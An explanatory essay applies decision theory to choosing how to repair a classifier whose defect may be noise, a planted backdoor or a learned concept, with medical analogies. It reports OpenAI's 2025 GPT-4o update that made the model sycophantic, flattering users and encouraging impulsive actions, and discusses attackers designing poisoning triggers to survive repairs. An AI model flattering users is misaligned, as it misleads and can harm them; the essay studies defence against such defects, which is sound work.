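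Manski's more basic complaint is that such theorems require choices to be consistent with one another but do not require beliefs to be realistic. An engineer who is certain, for no good reason, that nobody would ever attack the company can satisfy all of Savage's conditions and still choose a disastrous repair. The statistician James Berger, a leading advocate of the approach, gave the same warning in a passage that Manski quotes in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty* (2018). Berger said an analysis could be rational in a formal sense but "terrible in a practical sense if an inappropriate prior distribution is used". A prior distribution is the set of probabilities that someone starts with.

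According to *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), Savage denied that his own theory applies in "large worlds", which are situations too complex for anyone to think through every possibility in advance. A choice among three known causes may still be a large world, because the scores and probabilities depend on what attackers can do and on kinds of corruption that nobody has yet described.

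Giving every cause the same probability raises the company's probability of a backdoor from 0.1 to 0.33 and makes broad unlearning the best choice, with an expected score of 55, so it is not a neutral default. Manski notes that statisticians have proposed various default probabilities without agreeing on any, and that the default chosen affects the decision. He wrote in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007) that a subjective probability distribution is a form of knowledge, and that the decision maker may have no good basis for one.

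### Using a range of probabilities

A developer who cannot justify a single probability may still be able to justify a range. Suppose the engineers can only place the probability of a backdoor between 0.02 and 0.25, with the probability of a learned concept still at 0.2. Retraining and broad unlearning are the only serious candidates, and either could be better because the threshold of 0.17 falls within that range.

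The company can apply the worst-case rule to the expected scores instead of the original ones. Both repairs have their lowest expected scores when the probability of a backdoor is 0.25, with 55.25 for retraining and 60.5 for broad unlearning. A cautious company would therefore choose broad unlearning and would no longer have to withdraw the model.

The company can also apply the regret rule to the expected scores. Its largest shortfall is 5.25 points if it retrains, at a probability of 0.25, and 9.7 points if it chooses broad unlearning, at a probability of 0.02. The regret rule now favours retraining, although it favoured broad unlearning when the company used no probabilities.

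Manski found the same pattern in a medical example, in which a clinician chooses between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively. The clinician knows only a range for the probability of disease. Under the worst-case rule, the clinician acts as if the probability were at the top of the range, and under the regret rule, as if it were at the midpoint. The midpoint of the company's range is 0.135, which is below the threshold of 0.17, so the regret rule favours retraining.

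The engineers would still have to defend the ends of their range, but this is easier than defending a single number. They can also see that the upper end matters, because raising it from 0.25 to 0.4 would move the middle to 0.21, and the regret rule would then favour broad unlearning.

### When an attacker can anticipate the repair

The worst-case rule is better justified when the cause comes from an opponent who knows what the company will do. *Minimax Procedures*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes a game in which a statistician chooses a decision rule and an opponent who knows the choice then picks the conditions under which it performs worst. The statistician should therefore choose the rule whose worst result is best. Assuming the worst case is no longer pessimistic here, because the statistician can expect the opponent to choose it.

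If an attacker knows that the company always retrains, they can plant a trigger, and the company will score only 10. If the company always uses trigger removal, the attacker can swap the labels of two classes instead, and the company will score 20. Broad unlearning would score 35 against the same swap. An attacker who can produce any of the three causes can therefore limit each repair to its lowest score, so the company's best choice is withdrawal, whose lowest score, 40, is the highest.

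Expected value with fixed probabilities is unreliable here because the probabilities depend on the company's choice. The 10% chance of a backdoor might be accurate for companies in general, but it would be too low for one that has announced it deals with bad data by retraining. To account for this, an expected-value calculation needs a separate set of probabilities for each repair.

The attacker usually has to corrupt the data before the company repairs anything, so the attack depends on predicting the repair, which can be easy. The company may have published its procedure, or it may use the same well-known tool as everyone else. A law may require it to delete certain data, which makes camouflaged poisoning possible. An attacker who returns after an earlier repair has also seen how the company responded.

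Accidental errors don't depend on which repair the company will choose. A tired annotator is equally likely to label a cat "dog" whether the company later retrains the model or uses trigger removal, and the same is true of a confusion that comes from a misread guideline. Wald acknowledged in 1950 that we can hardly say that nature wants to maximise our losses, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since nature's choice is unknown. This argument is much weaker than the one about a real opponent, because not knowing the cause is no reason to think it is the most harmful one.

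A company that does not know whether it faces an accident or an attack can combine the two cases. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of an attacker who predicts the repair and can produce any of the three causes. Otherwise the cause is an accident, and the engineers keep their earlier ratio of 0.7 to 0.2 between noise and a learned concept. In an accident, the average score is 72.8 for retraining and 62.2 for broad unlearning. In an attack, the scores are 10 and 35. The expected scores are

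$$\text{retraining: } 72.8 - 62.8\lambda, \qquad \text{broad unlearning: } 62.2 - 27.2\lambda$$

Retraining is best when $\lambda$ is below about 0.30, broad unlearning is best between about 0.30 and 0.82, and withdrawing the model is best above that. So even if the opponent would be well informed, the worst-case choice is justified only if the company is fairly sure that the opponent exists.

The threshold of 0.82 may be too low, because it assumes that the attacker wants to minimize the company's score. Many attackers have a more specific goal, such as making the classifier give a particular answer on demand, and confusing cats with dogs would not help them. If the attacker can choose only between noise and a backdoor, the worst score for broad unlearning is 60, compared with 40 for withdrawal. Withdrawal is then never the best choice, however likely an attack is. Retraining is still risky,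 and broad unlearning becomes the better choice when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.17.

When the attacker has only these two options, the company can also do slightly better by choosing its repair at random. If it uses trigger removal with probability one seventh and broad unlearning otherwise, an attacker who knows these probabilities but not which repair the company will use can push the expected score no lower than 63.6. The attacker can push it to 60 if the company always uses broad unlearning. The benefit disappears if the attacker learns the company's choice before preparing the data.

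The larger danger is that the attacker designs the trigger to survive the repair, in which case the backdoor scores in the table would be too high. Trigger removal scores 85 against an ordinary trigger, but it might score only 30 against one designed this way. Broad unlearning would then dominate trigger removal, scoring higher for all three causes, and the company should drop trigger removal no matter how likely a backdoor is.

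The attacker could also adapt to broad unlearning. If that repair's backdoor score fell from 60 to below 40, the worst-case rule would again lead to withdrawal, even if the company had ruled out a learned concept. Published results give little guidance on how far these scores would fall, so a company that expects a capable attacker should take its backdoor scores from tests in which the people planting the trigger know which repair the company will use.

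## Testing before repairing: what a diagnosis is worth

The company could investigate the cause before choosing a repair. The engineers might add the pale mark to new photographs, or run a scanner that searches the model for triggers. Either test takes time and money, and the result may be wrong. Investigating is worthwhile only if the result could lead the company to choose a different repair and that repair is enough of an improvement to justify the time and money.

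### What certainty would be worth

Imagine a test that always identifies the cause. The company would retrain if the cause was noise, remove the trigger if it was a backdoor, and withdraw the model if it was a learned concept. These actions score 85, 85 and 40. With the engineers' probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the average score is

$$0.7 \times 85 + 0.1 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 40 = 76$$

Without the test, the company's best choice by expected value is retraining, which scores 66.5. The difference of 9.5 points is the *value of perfect information*:

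$$V_{\text{perfect}} = \sum_s p(s)\max_a u(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

No real test can be worth more than 9.5 points, so the company can reject any investigation that would make it lose more than that, regardless of its accuracy.

The figure also shows that the engineers should test for a backdoor first, even though it is the least likely cause. If the cause is noise, knowing this gains nothing, because the company would have retrained anyway. If it is a backdoor, switching from retraining to trigger removal gains 75 points. The chance of a backdoor is 10%, so this contributes 7.5 points to the figure. A learned concept contributes the other 2, because withdrawal scores only 10 points more than retraining.

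### A test that is sometimes wrong

As an illustration, suppose a scanner flags the model with probability 0.8 if the cause of its defect is a backdoor, 0.1 if it is noise and 0.3 if it is a learned concept. The probability is higher for a learned concept than for noise because a scanner can mistake a strong natural pattern for a trigger.

The company multiplies the probability of each cause by the chance of a flag if that cause is the real one. This gives 0.07 for noise, 0.08 for a backdoor and 0.06 for a learned concept, which add up to a 21% chance that the scanner flags the model. Dividing each number by 0.21 gives probabilities after a flag of 33%, 38% and 29%. A backdoor is now the most likely cause, though its probability is still below 50%. The table shows the expected score of each action after each result.

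| Action | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 40.7 | 73.4 |
| Trigger removal | 46.4 | 25.6 |
| Broad unlearning | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Withdraw the model | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The company should retrain if the scanner finds nothing and use broad unlearning if it raises a flag. Although the scanner looks for triggers, trigger removal would be the wrong response to a flag, because 62% of flags have another explanation and trigger removal does badly in those cases.

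Averaged over both results, the company scores 69.75, so the test is worth 3.25 points. For a test with possible results $r$, the general formula is

$$V_{\text{test}} = \sum_r \max_a \sum_s p(s)\Pr(r \mid s)\,u(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

This value is never negative for someone who maximises expected value, because they can always ignore the result. It is zero when every result leads to the action they would have chosen anyway.

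The same scanner is worth more to a company with different starting beliefs. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best choice without a test is broad unlearning, with an expected score of 60. If the scanner flags the model, the probability of a backdoor rises to 69%, which makes trigger removal the best choice. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 9% and retraining becomes best. Both results now change the company's choice, and the test raises the expected score by 5.9 points, to 65.9.

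False alarms can wipe out these gains. Suppose the first set of probabilities holds, but the scanner also flags 40% of the models whose defect is only noise. This rate is plausible because up to 40% of the clean models in one detection competition had natural triggers. A flag is then such weak evidence about the cause that broad unlearning is barely better than retraining, and the test is worth 0.1 points.

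A graded result is worth more than a plain yes or no. Suppose the scanner labels each flag strong or weak, and the overall rate of flags stays the same as before. A strong flag appears with probability 0.6 if the cause is a backdoor, 0.01 if it is noise and 0.05 if it is a learned concept. Seeing one raises the probability of a backdoor to 78% and justifies trigger removal, while a weak flag still leads to broad unlearning. The distinction raises the test's value from 3.25 to about 4.3 points.

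The first result also affects whether a second test is worth running. After a flag, knowing the cause for certain would be worth a further 16 points, compared with 3.7 points after no flag. So the company can start with a cheap scan and reserve expensive work, such as training dozens of models on the known bad photographs, for a model that the scanner has flagged.

### The same test under the three rules

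The company can still take a test into account under the worst-case and regret rules, even though they do not use probabilities for the causes. It first plans what it will do after each test result. It then uses the scanner's error rates to calculate the plan's average score under each cause.

Under the regret rule, the best simple plan is to remove the trigger if the scanner raises a flag and retrain otherwise. If the cause is noise, the scanner raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and each false alarm loses the company 60 points, so the average regret is 6. If the cause is a backdoor, the scanner misses it 20% of the time, and each miss loses 75 points, so the average regret is 15. If the cause is a learned concept, the average regret is $0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 10 = 13$. The plan's highest average regret is therefore 15, compared with 25 for the best single repair without a test.

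Under the worst-case rule, the test has no value. If the cause is a learned concept, withdrawing the model scores 40 and each of the three repairs scores 35 or less. Any plan that sometimes uses a repair therefore averages below 40 in that case, so the company withdraws the model whatever the scanner finds.

| What the company measures | No test | The scanner | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected score | 66.5 | 69.75 | 76 |
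| Smallest possible largest regret | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Highest guaranteed score | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Even a perfect test does not raise the guaranteed score, because the cause might be a learned concept, and no option scores above 40 in that case. The company would still be foolish to refuse a free test, because with perfect information it would score 85 in two of the three states and 40 in the third, and so would never do worse than by withdrawing the model immediately.

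The scanner result is an example of a more general problem. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, studied a policy maker deciding whether to adopt a new policy. In their main example, she has estimates of the policy's effect in other countries and knows only a limit on how much the effect can differ between similar countries. Even unlimited data from abroad might not reveal whether the policy would help at home. They prove that, in a broad class of such problems, she will keep the existing policy regardless of the data if she follows the worst-case rule.

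A developer who relies on published repair experiments is in a similar position. Those experiments used other models and data, so more of them would not necessarily show which repair will work on the developer's own model.

The regret rule does use the data. But when the data leave enough uncertainty, Montiel Olea and colleagues find that infinitely many rules are equally good by this standard, and all of them choose at random for at least some data. Random choice can also help the company. If it responds to a clean scan with broad unlearning about 41% of the time and retraining otherwise, the largest average regret falls from 15 to about 11.6.

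The regret rule also requires the company to commit to its plan before seeing the result. A flag does not rule out any of the three causes. If the engineers ran the scanner and then applied the regret rule afresh, they would have the same regret table as before and would choose broad unlearning, whatever the scanner had found. Expected value does not have this problem, because the result changes the probabilities.

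The scanner does have value for a cautious company that applies the worst-case rule to a range of probabilities. With the earlier range of 0.02 to 0.25 for a backdoor, broad unlearning without a test guarantees an expected score of 60.5. With the scanner, removing the trigger after a flag and retraining otherwise guarantees 66.35. The test is worth 5.85 points to this company, more than it was worth under the expected-value rule with the original probabilities.

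### When doctors treat, test or wait

Doctors face the same kind of choice when a patient might have a disease and the treatment has side effects. Medical researchers worked out a standard answer decades ago. It begins with the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. If $H$ is the harm of treating a healthy patient and $B$ is the benefit of treating a sick one, this *treatment threshold* is

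$$p^* = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the harm is 10 and the benefit is 40, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 20%.

A test can change the decision only if its possible results would put the probability on opposite sides of this threshold. National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test for a patient who probably has heart disease. An abnormal result would put the probability at 98% and a normal one at 76%. A doctor who treats at 50% or above would treat the patient either way, so the test wouldn't help with that decision.

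Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two further thresholds that divide patients into three groups. Below the *testing threshold*, disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only between the two. If the test detects a share $s$ of sick patients, wrongly gives a positive result for a share $f$ of healthy ones, and has a harm or cost of $k$, the thresholds are

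$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{fH + k}{fH + sB}, \qquad p_{\text{treat}} = \frac{(1-f)H - k}{(1-f)H + (1-s)B}$$

With $H = 10$, $B = 40$, $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, a free test is worthwhile when the probability of disease is between 3% and 53%. If the test costs 1 point, the range narrows to 6–47%. At the lower end, most positive results are false alarms, and at the upper end, too many negative results are missed cases.

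The company has more than two actions, but its thresholds work in the same way. If the probability of a learned concept stays at 20% and scanning carries no penalty, the scan can change the company's choice when the probability of a backdoor is between about 2% and 76%. Whatever the scan result, the company should retrain below this range and remove the trigger above it. A 2-point penalty for scanning narrows the range to about 7% to 71%. The engineers' estimate of 10% is inside both ranges, but close to the lower end of the second.

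These calculations assume that the test's error rates are fixed. But many tests produce a number, and the error rates depend on the cut-off someone chooses for a positive result. The best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this makes doctors test too little. A company might likewise dismiss a scanner because of its default error rates when a different cut-off would make it useful.

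### When the accuracy of the test is also uncertain

A doctor can look up a test's error rates from clinical trials, whereas a developer may not know how often a scanner would miss a new attacker's trigger. Manski (2013), in *Diagnostic testing and treatment under ambiguity*, examines the case where doctors also lack these error rates. He considers a common practice in which doctors give aggressive treatment only to patients who test positive and monitor everyone else, including those who were never tested.

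The records of such a clinic show how patients who tested positive fared under treatment, but not how they would have fared without it. They also don't show how patients who tested negative would have responded to treatment, or what the test would have found in untested patients. The doctor can narrow the possible answers with credible assumptions, but often cannot tell which policy is best. Manski concludes that the right care then depends on the doctor's aims and decision rule as well as the evidence.

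A developer that removes triggers only from flagged models would build up the same kind of incomplete record, because it would never learn how those models would have performed after retraining. Unlike a doctor with a patient, though, the developer can copy the faulty model, apply each of the three repairs to a separate copy, and compare the results on the photographs it has checked by hand. This fills some of the gaps but takes extra computing.

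In later work on tuberculosis, Rachel Cassidy and Manski studied doctors who must decide whether to test and whether to prescribe antibiotics. The World Health Organization endorsed a new test called Xpert in 2010. Trials found it faster and more accurate than the usual microscope examination of samples, but further trials found that it did not reduce illness or deaths. A likely explanation is that many doctors were already treating patients based on their symptoms, so a better test changed few treatments.

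Finding the best overall plan by minimax regret is complicated when so much is unknown, so Cassidy and Manski suggest applying the rule separately to four decisions: whether to test, and whether to treat patients with a positive result, a negative result or no test. If the best option is unclear, the rule again divides similar patients between the two options. This split also serves as an experiment, because the results show how accurate the test is and who benefits from treatment. The approach would suit a large developer that repairs many models more than a company with one faulty classifier.

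Uncertainty about the probabilities does not always make testing more attractive. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) models a decision maker who dislikes not knowing the correct probability. If the probability of disease is uncertain, both of Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds fall, so the decision maker starts testing at a lower probability of disease but also switches from testing to immediate treatment at a lower one. If the probability that treatment fails is uncertain, the decision maker becomes less willing to treat. In both cases the range in which testing is best shifts, and it may widen or narrow. A developer worried about an unknown backdoor could therefore reasonably skip the test and apply a repair that works against backdoors.

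A related mistake is to demand too much certainty before acting on a result. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov discuss an early COVID-19 trial in which 99 patients received the drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir and 100 received standard care. After 28 days, 19.2% of the patients given the combination had died, compared with 25.0% of those given standard care. The difference could have been due to chance, and a US government panel described the results as negative and recommended against the combination.

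Suppose a drug lowers deaths from 25% to 20%. If doctors adopt it only when the result passes the conventional 5% significance test, they will stay with standard care after 87% of trials of this size. If they choose whichever treatment had fewer deaths in the trial, they will stay with standard care after 21%. The second rule leads them to adopt a harmful drug more often, but its largest average loss, over all possible death rates, is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the conventional rule.

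The same issue arises with the company's scanner. After a flag, the probability of a backdoor is only 38%, but broad unlearning scores about 15 points more than retraining. The test is valuable only because a flag leads the engineers to switch from retraining to broad unlearning, so they would gain nothing from the scan if they ignored the flag because they were not 95% sure.

### How long the company can afford to wait

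A test also takes time, and the faulty model may stay in service while the engineers investigate. Suppose the company plans to use the repaired model for a year. The scores can then stand for the quality of the service in each week. Let $T$ be the total number of weeks, $t$ the number the test takes, $u_{\text{wait}}$ the expected score while the company waits, $u_{\text{now}}$ the expected score of the best repair without a test, and $V$ the value of the test. Waiting for the result is better if

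$$t\,u_{\text{wait}} + (T-t)(u_{\text{now}} + V) > T\,u_{\text{now}}$$

which gives a break-even time of

$$t^* = T\,\frac{V}{u_{\text{now}} + V - u_{\text{wait}}}$$

Suppose the unrepaired model scores 60 under noise, 5 under a backdoor and 15 under a learned concept. Its expected score is 45.5. With $u_{\text{now}} = 66.5$, $V = 3.25$ and $T = 52$, the break-even time is seven weeks. A scan that takes a few days is clearly worth doing, but a three-month study is not, even if it is free.

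The break-even time depends heavily on what the company does in the meantime.

| What users get during the test | Expected score | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff label pictures by hand | 40 | 5.7 weeks |
| The faulty model | 45.5 | 7.0 weeks |
| A copy repaired by broad unlearning | 62 | 21.8 weeks |
| A retrained copy | 66.5 | 52 weeks |

In the last case, the company puts its best guess into service immediately and tests the original model in the background. Waiting then costs nothing compared with retraining and never testing, so the break-even time is the whole year. The company still has to pay for the test, and 21% of the time it will have to pay for a second repair. (The calculation ignores how long the repairs themselves take, which is reasonable for a small classifier but not for a large language model.)

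The interim choice also depends on how much the company fears an attack. If the probability of a learned concept stays at 0.2 and the probability of a backdoor is above 0.2, temporarily withdrawing the faulty model scores higher than leaving it in service. A retrained copy has the highest average score, but it scores only 10 if there is a backdoor. A copy repaired by broad unlearning has an expected score 4.5 points lower, but it scores 60 if there is a backdoor. The company may prefer that copy if an attacker could do lasting damage within a few weeks, because weekly averages are a poor guide to damage that good scores later would not undo.

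Emergency medicine also allows less time for diagnosis when delay is more dangerous. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often have to treat it before they know which microbe is responsible. HCN's *2026 Pediatric Sepsis Guidelines Update* summarises the current advice for children. Doctors should start antimicrobial drugs within one hour if they suspect septic shock, the most dangerous form, but have up to three hours to evaluate a child who probably has sepsis without shock.

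### Repairs that destroy the evidence

Sepsis also shows that treating before testing can make diagnosis harder. To identify the microbe, a laboratory tries to grow it from a blood sample. Antibiotics given before the sample is taken can stop the microbe from growing in the sample, even if the patient is still infected.

*Use of Antimicrobials for Bloodstream Infections in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a study of 599 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock. The laboratory found microbes in 50.6% of patients sampled before antibiotics and 27.7% of those sampled after. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but 35 patients were sampled both before and after. Of the 20 who tested positive before treatment, only 9 still did afterwards. In a more recent hospital study, *In-depth analysis of sampling practice and yield of blood cultures*, 9.0% of sample bottles filled before treatment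 were positive, compared with 2.8% of those filled after it had begun.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* therefore recommend taking blood as soon as possible, ideally before the first dose. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* adds that sampling should not meaningfully delay treatment, particularly in septic shock. Doctors can meet both aims because taking blood is quick and the laboratory can test the sample after treatment has started.

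Repairing a model can hide evidence in the same way. A partial repair may weaken the model's reaction to the pale mark enough that the engineers' test misses it, even though the backdoor can return later, as some suppressed backdoors have. Suppose the company overwrites its only copy of the faulty model and then scans the repaired one. If the scanner's chance of detecting a backdoor falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the test's value falls from 3.25 points to 1.25. At a detection rate of 0.15, the test is worthless because a flag no longer justifies switching from retraining to broad unlearning.

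The company should therefore save a copy of the original model before it changes anything. Copying a file takes far less time and money than taking blood from a patient, and the copy does not deteriorate. The engineers can run as many tests on it as they like, including tests developed later, and can start again from it if the first repair fails. Several unlearning methods also need the original weights, so a company that has overwritten them may be unable to use a better repair.

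Some diagnoses require more than the model's weights. To compare the bad photographs with one another, engineers need the training data, including the photographs the company wants to delete. To find out when a language model developed an unwanted behavior, they need copies of the model saved during training and the grader that scored its attempts. They also need the inputs that led to complaints, because a trigger may appear in only a few of them.

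Keeping this material is risky because someone might put the faulty model back into service by mistake, or an attacker who knows the trigger could gain access and exploit it. The company can reduce both risks by storing the model where the public service cannot reach it. A legal requirement to delete some of the training data is harder to handle, because the company may then have to finish its tests before the deadline.

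### How OpenAI undid an update before diagnosing it

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's response.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Over the following two days, it monitored how people used the model and what they reported. By Sunday, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), expecting this to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and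 avoid introducing new problems. OpenAI carried out its full investigation afterwards.

The rollback did not depend on knowing the cause. The previous version had not received the update, so it lacked whatever the update had introduced, whether that was bad data, a planted behaviour or a flawed reward. Restoring it would score fairly well in every column of the score table. The main drawback was losing the update's improvements for a while. Changing the system prompt was even quicker and just as easy to reverse, but it left the faulty model in place, so it made sense as a way to limit harm until the rollback was complete.

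OpenAI's explanation also changed as it learned more. In its first statement, from late April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025), who quoted the statement, called the post "relatively thin". In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI pointed to a combination of changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

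If this is right, the defect was a concept the model learned from the training signal. Retraining with the same rewards would probably have brought it back, so the diagnosis was valuable for the next version even though it was not needed for the rollback. OpenAI describes its conclusions as an early assessment, and the account does not report an experiment that removed one change at a time to measure each one's effect.

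In this episode, the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases could not detect the defect because none of them measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

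Users may be at least as likely to approve of a model that flatters them as of one that does not, so their approval was no evidence against sycophancy, however many people took part. The testers' impressions were vague, but they deserved more weight because they were more likely to occur if the model had a problem. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and will block a release because of such impressions even when the other results look good.

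OpenAI could go back to a version from a few days earlier because the defect had arrived with a particular update. The photograph company may not have that option. If the 500 corrupted photographs were in its data from the beginning, every earlier version of its classifier may have the same defect. The company would then need a different interim step, such as putting a repaired copy into service or sending doubtful pictures to staff, while the engineers test the original.
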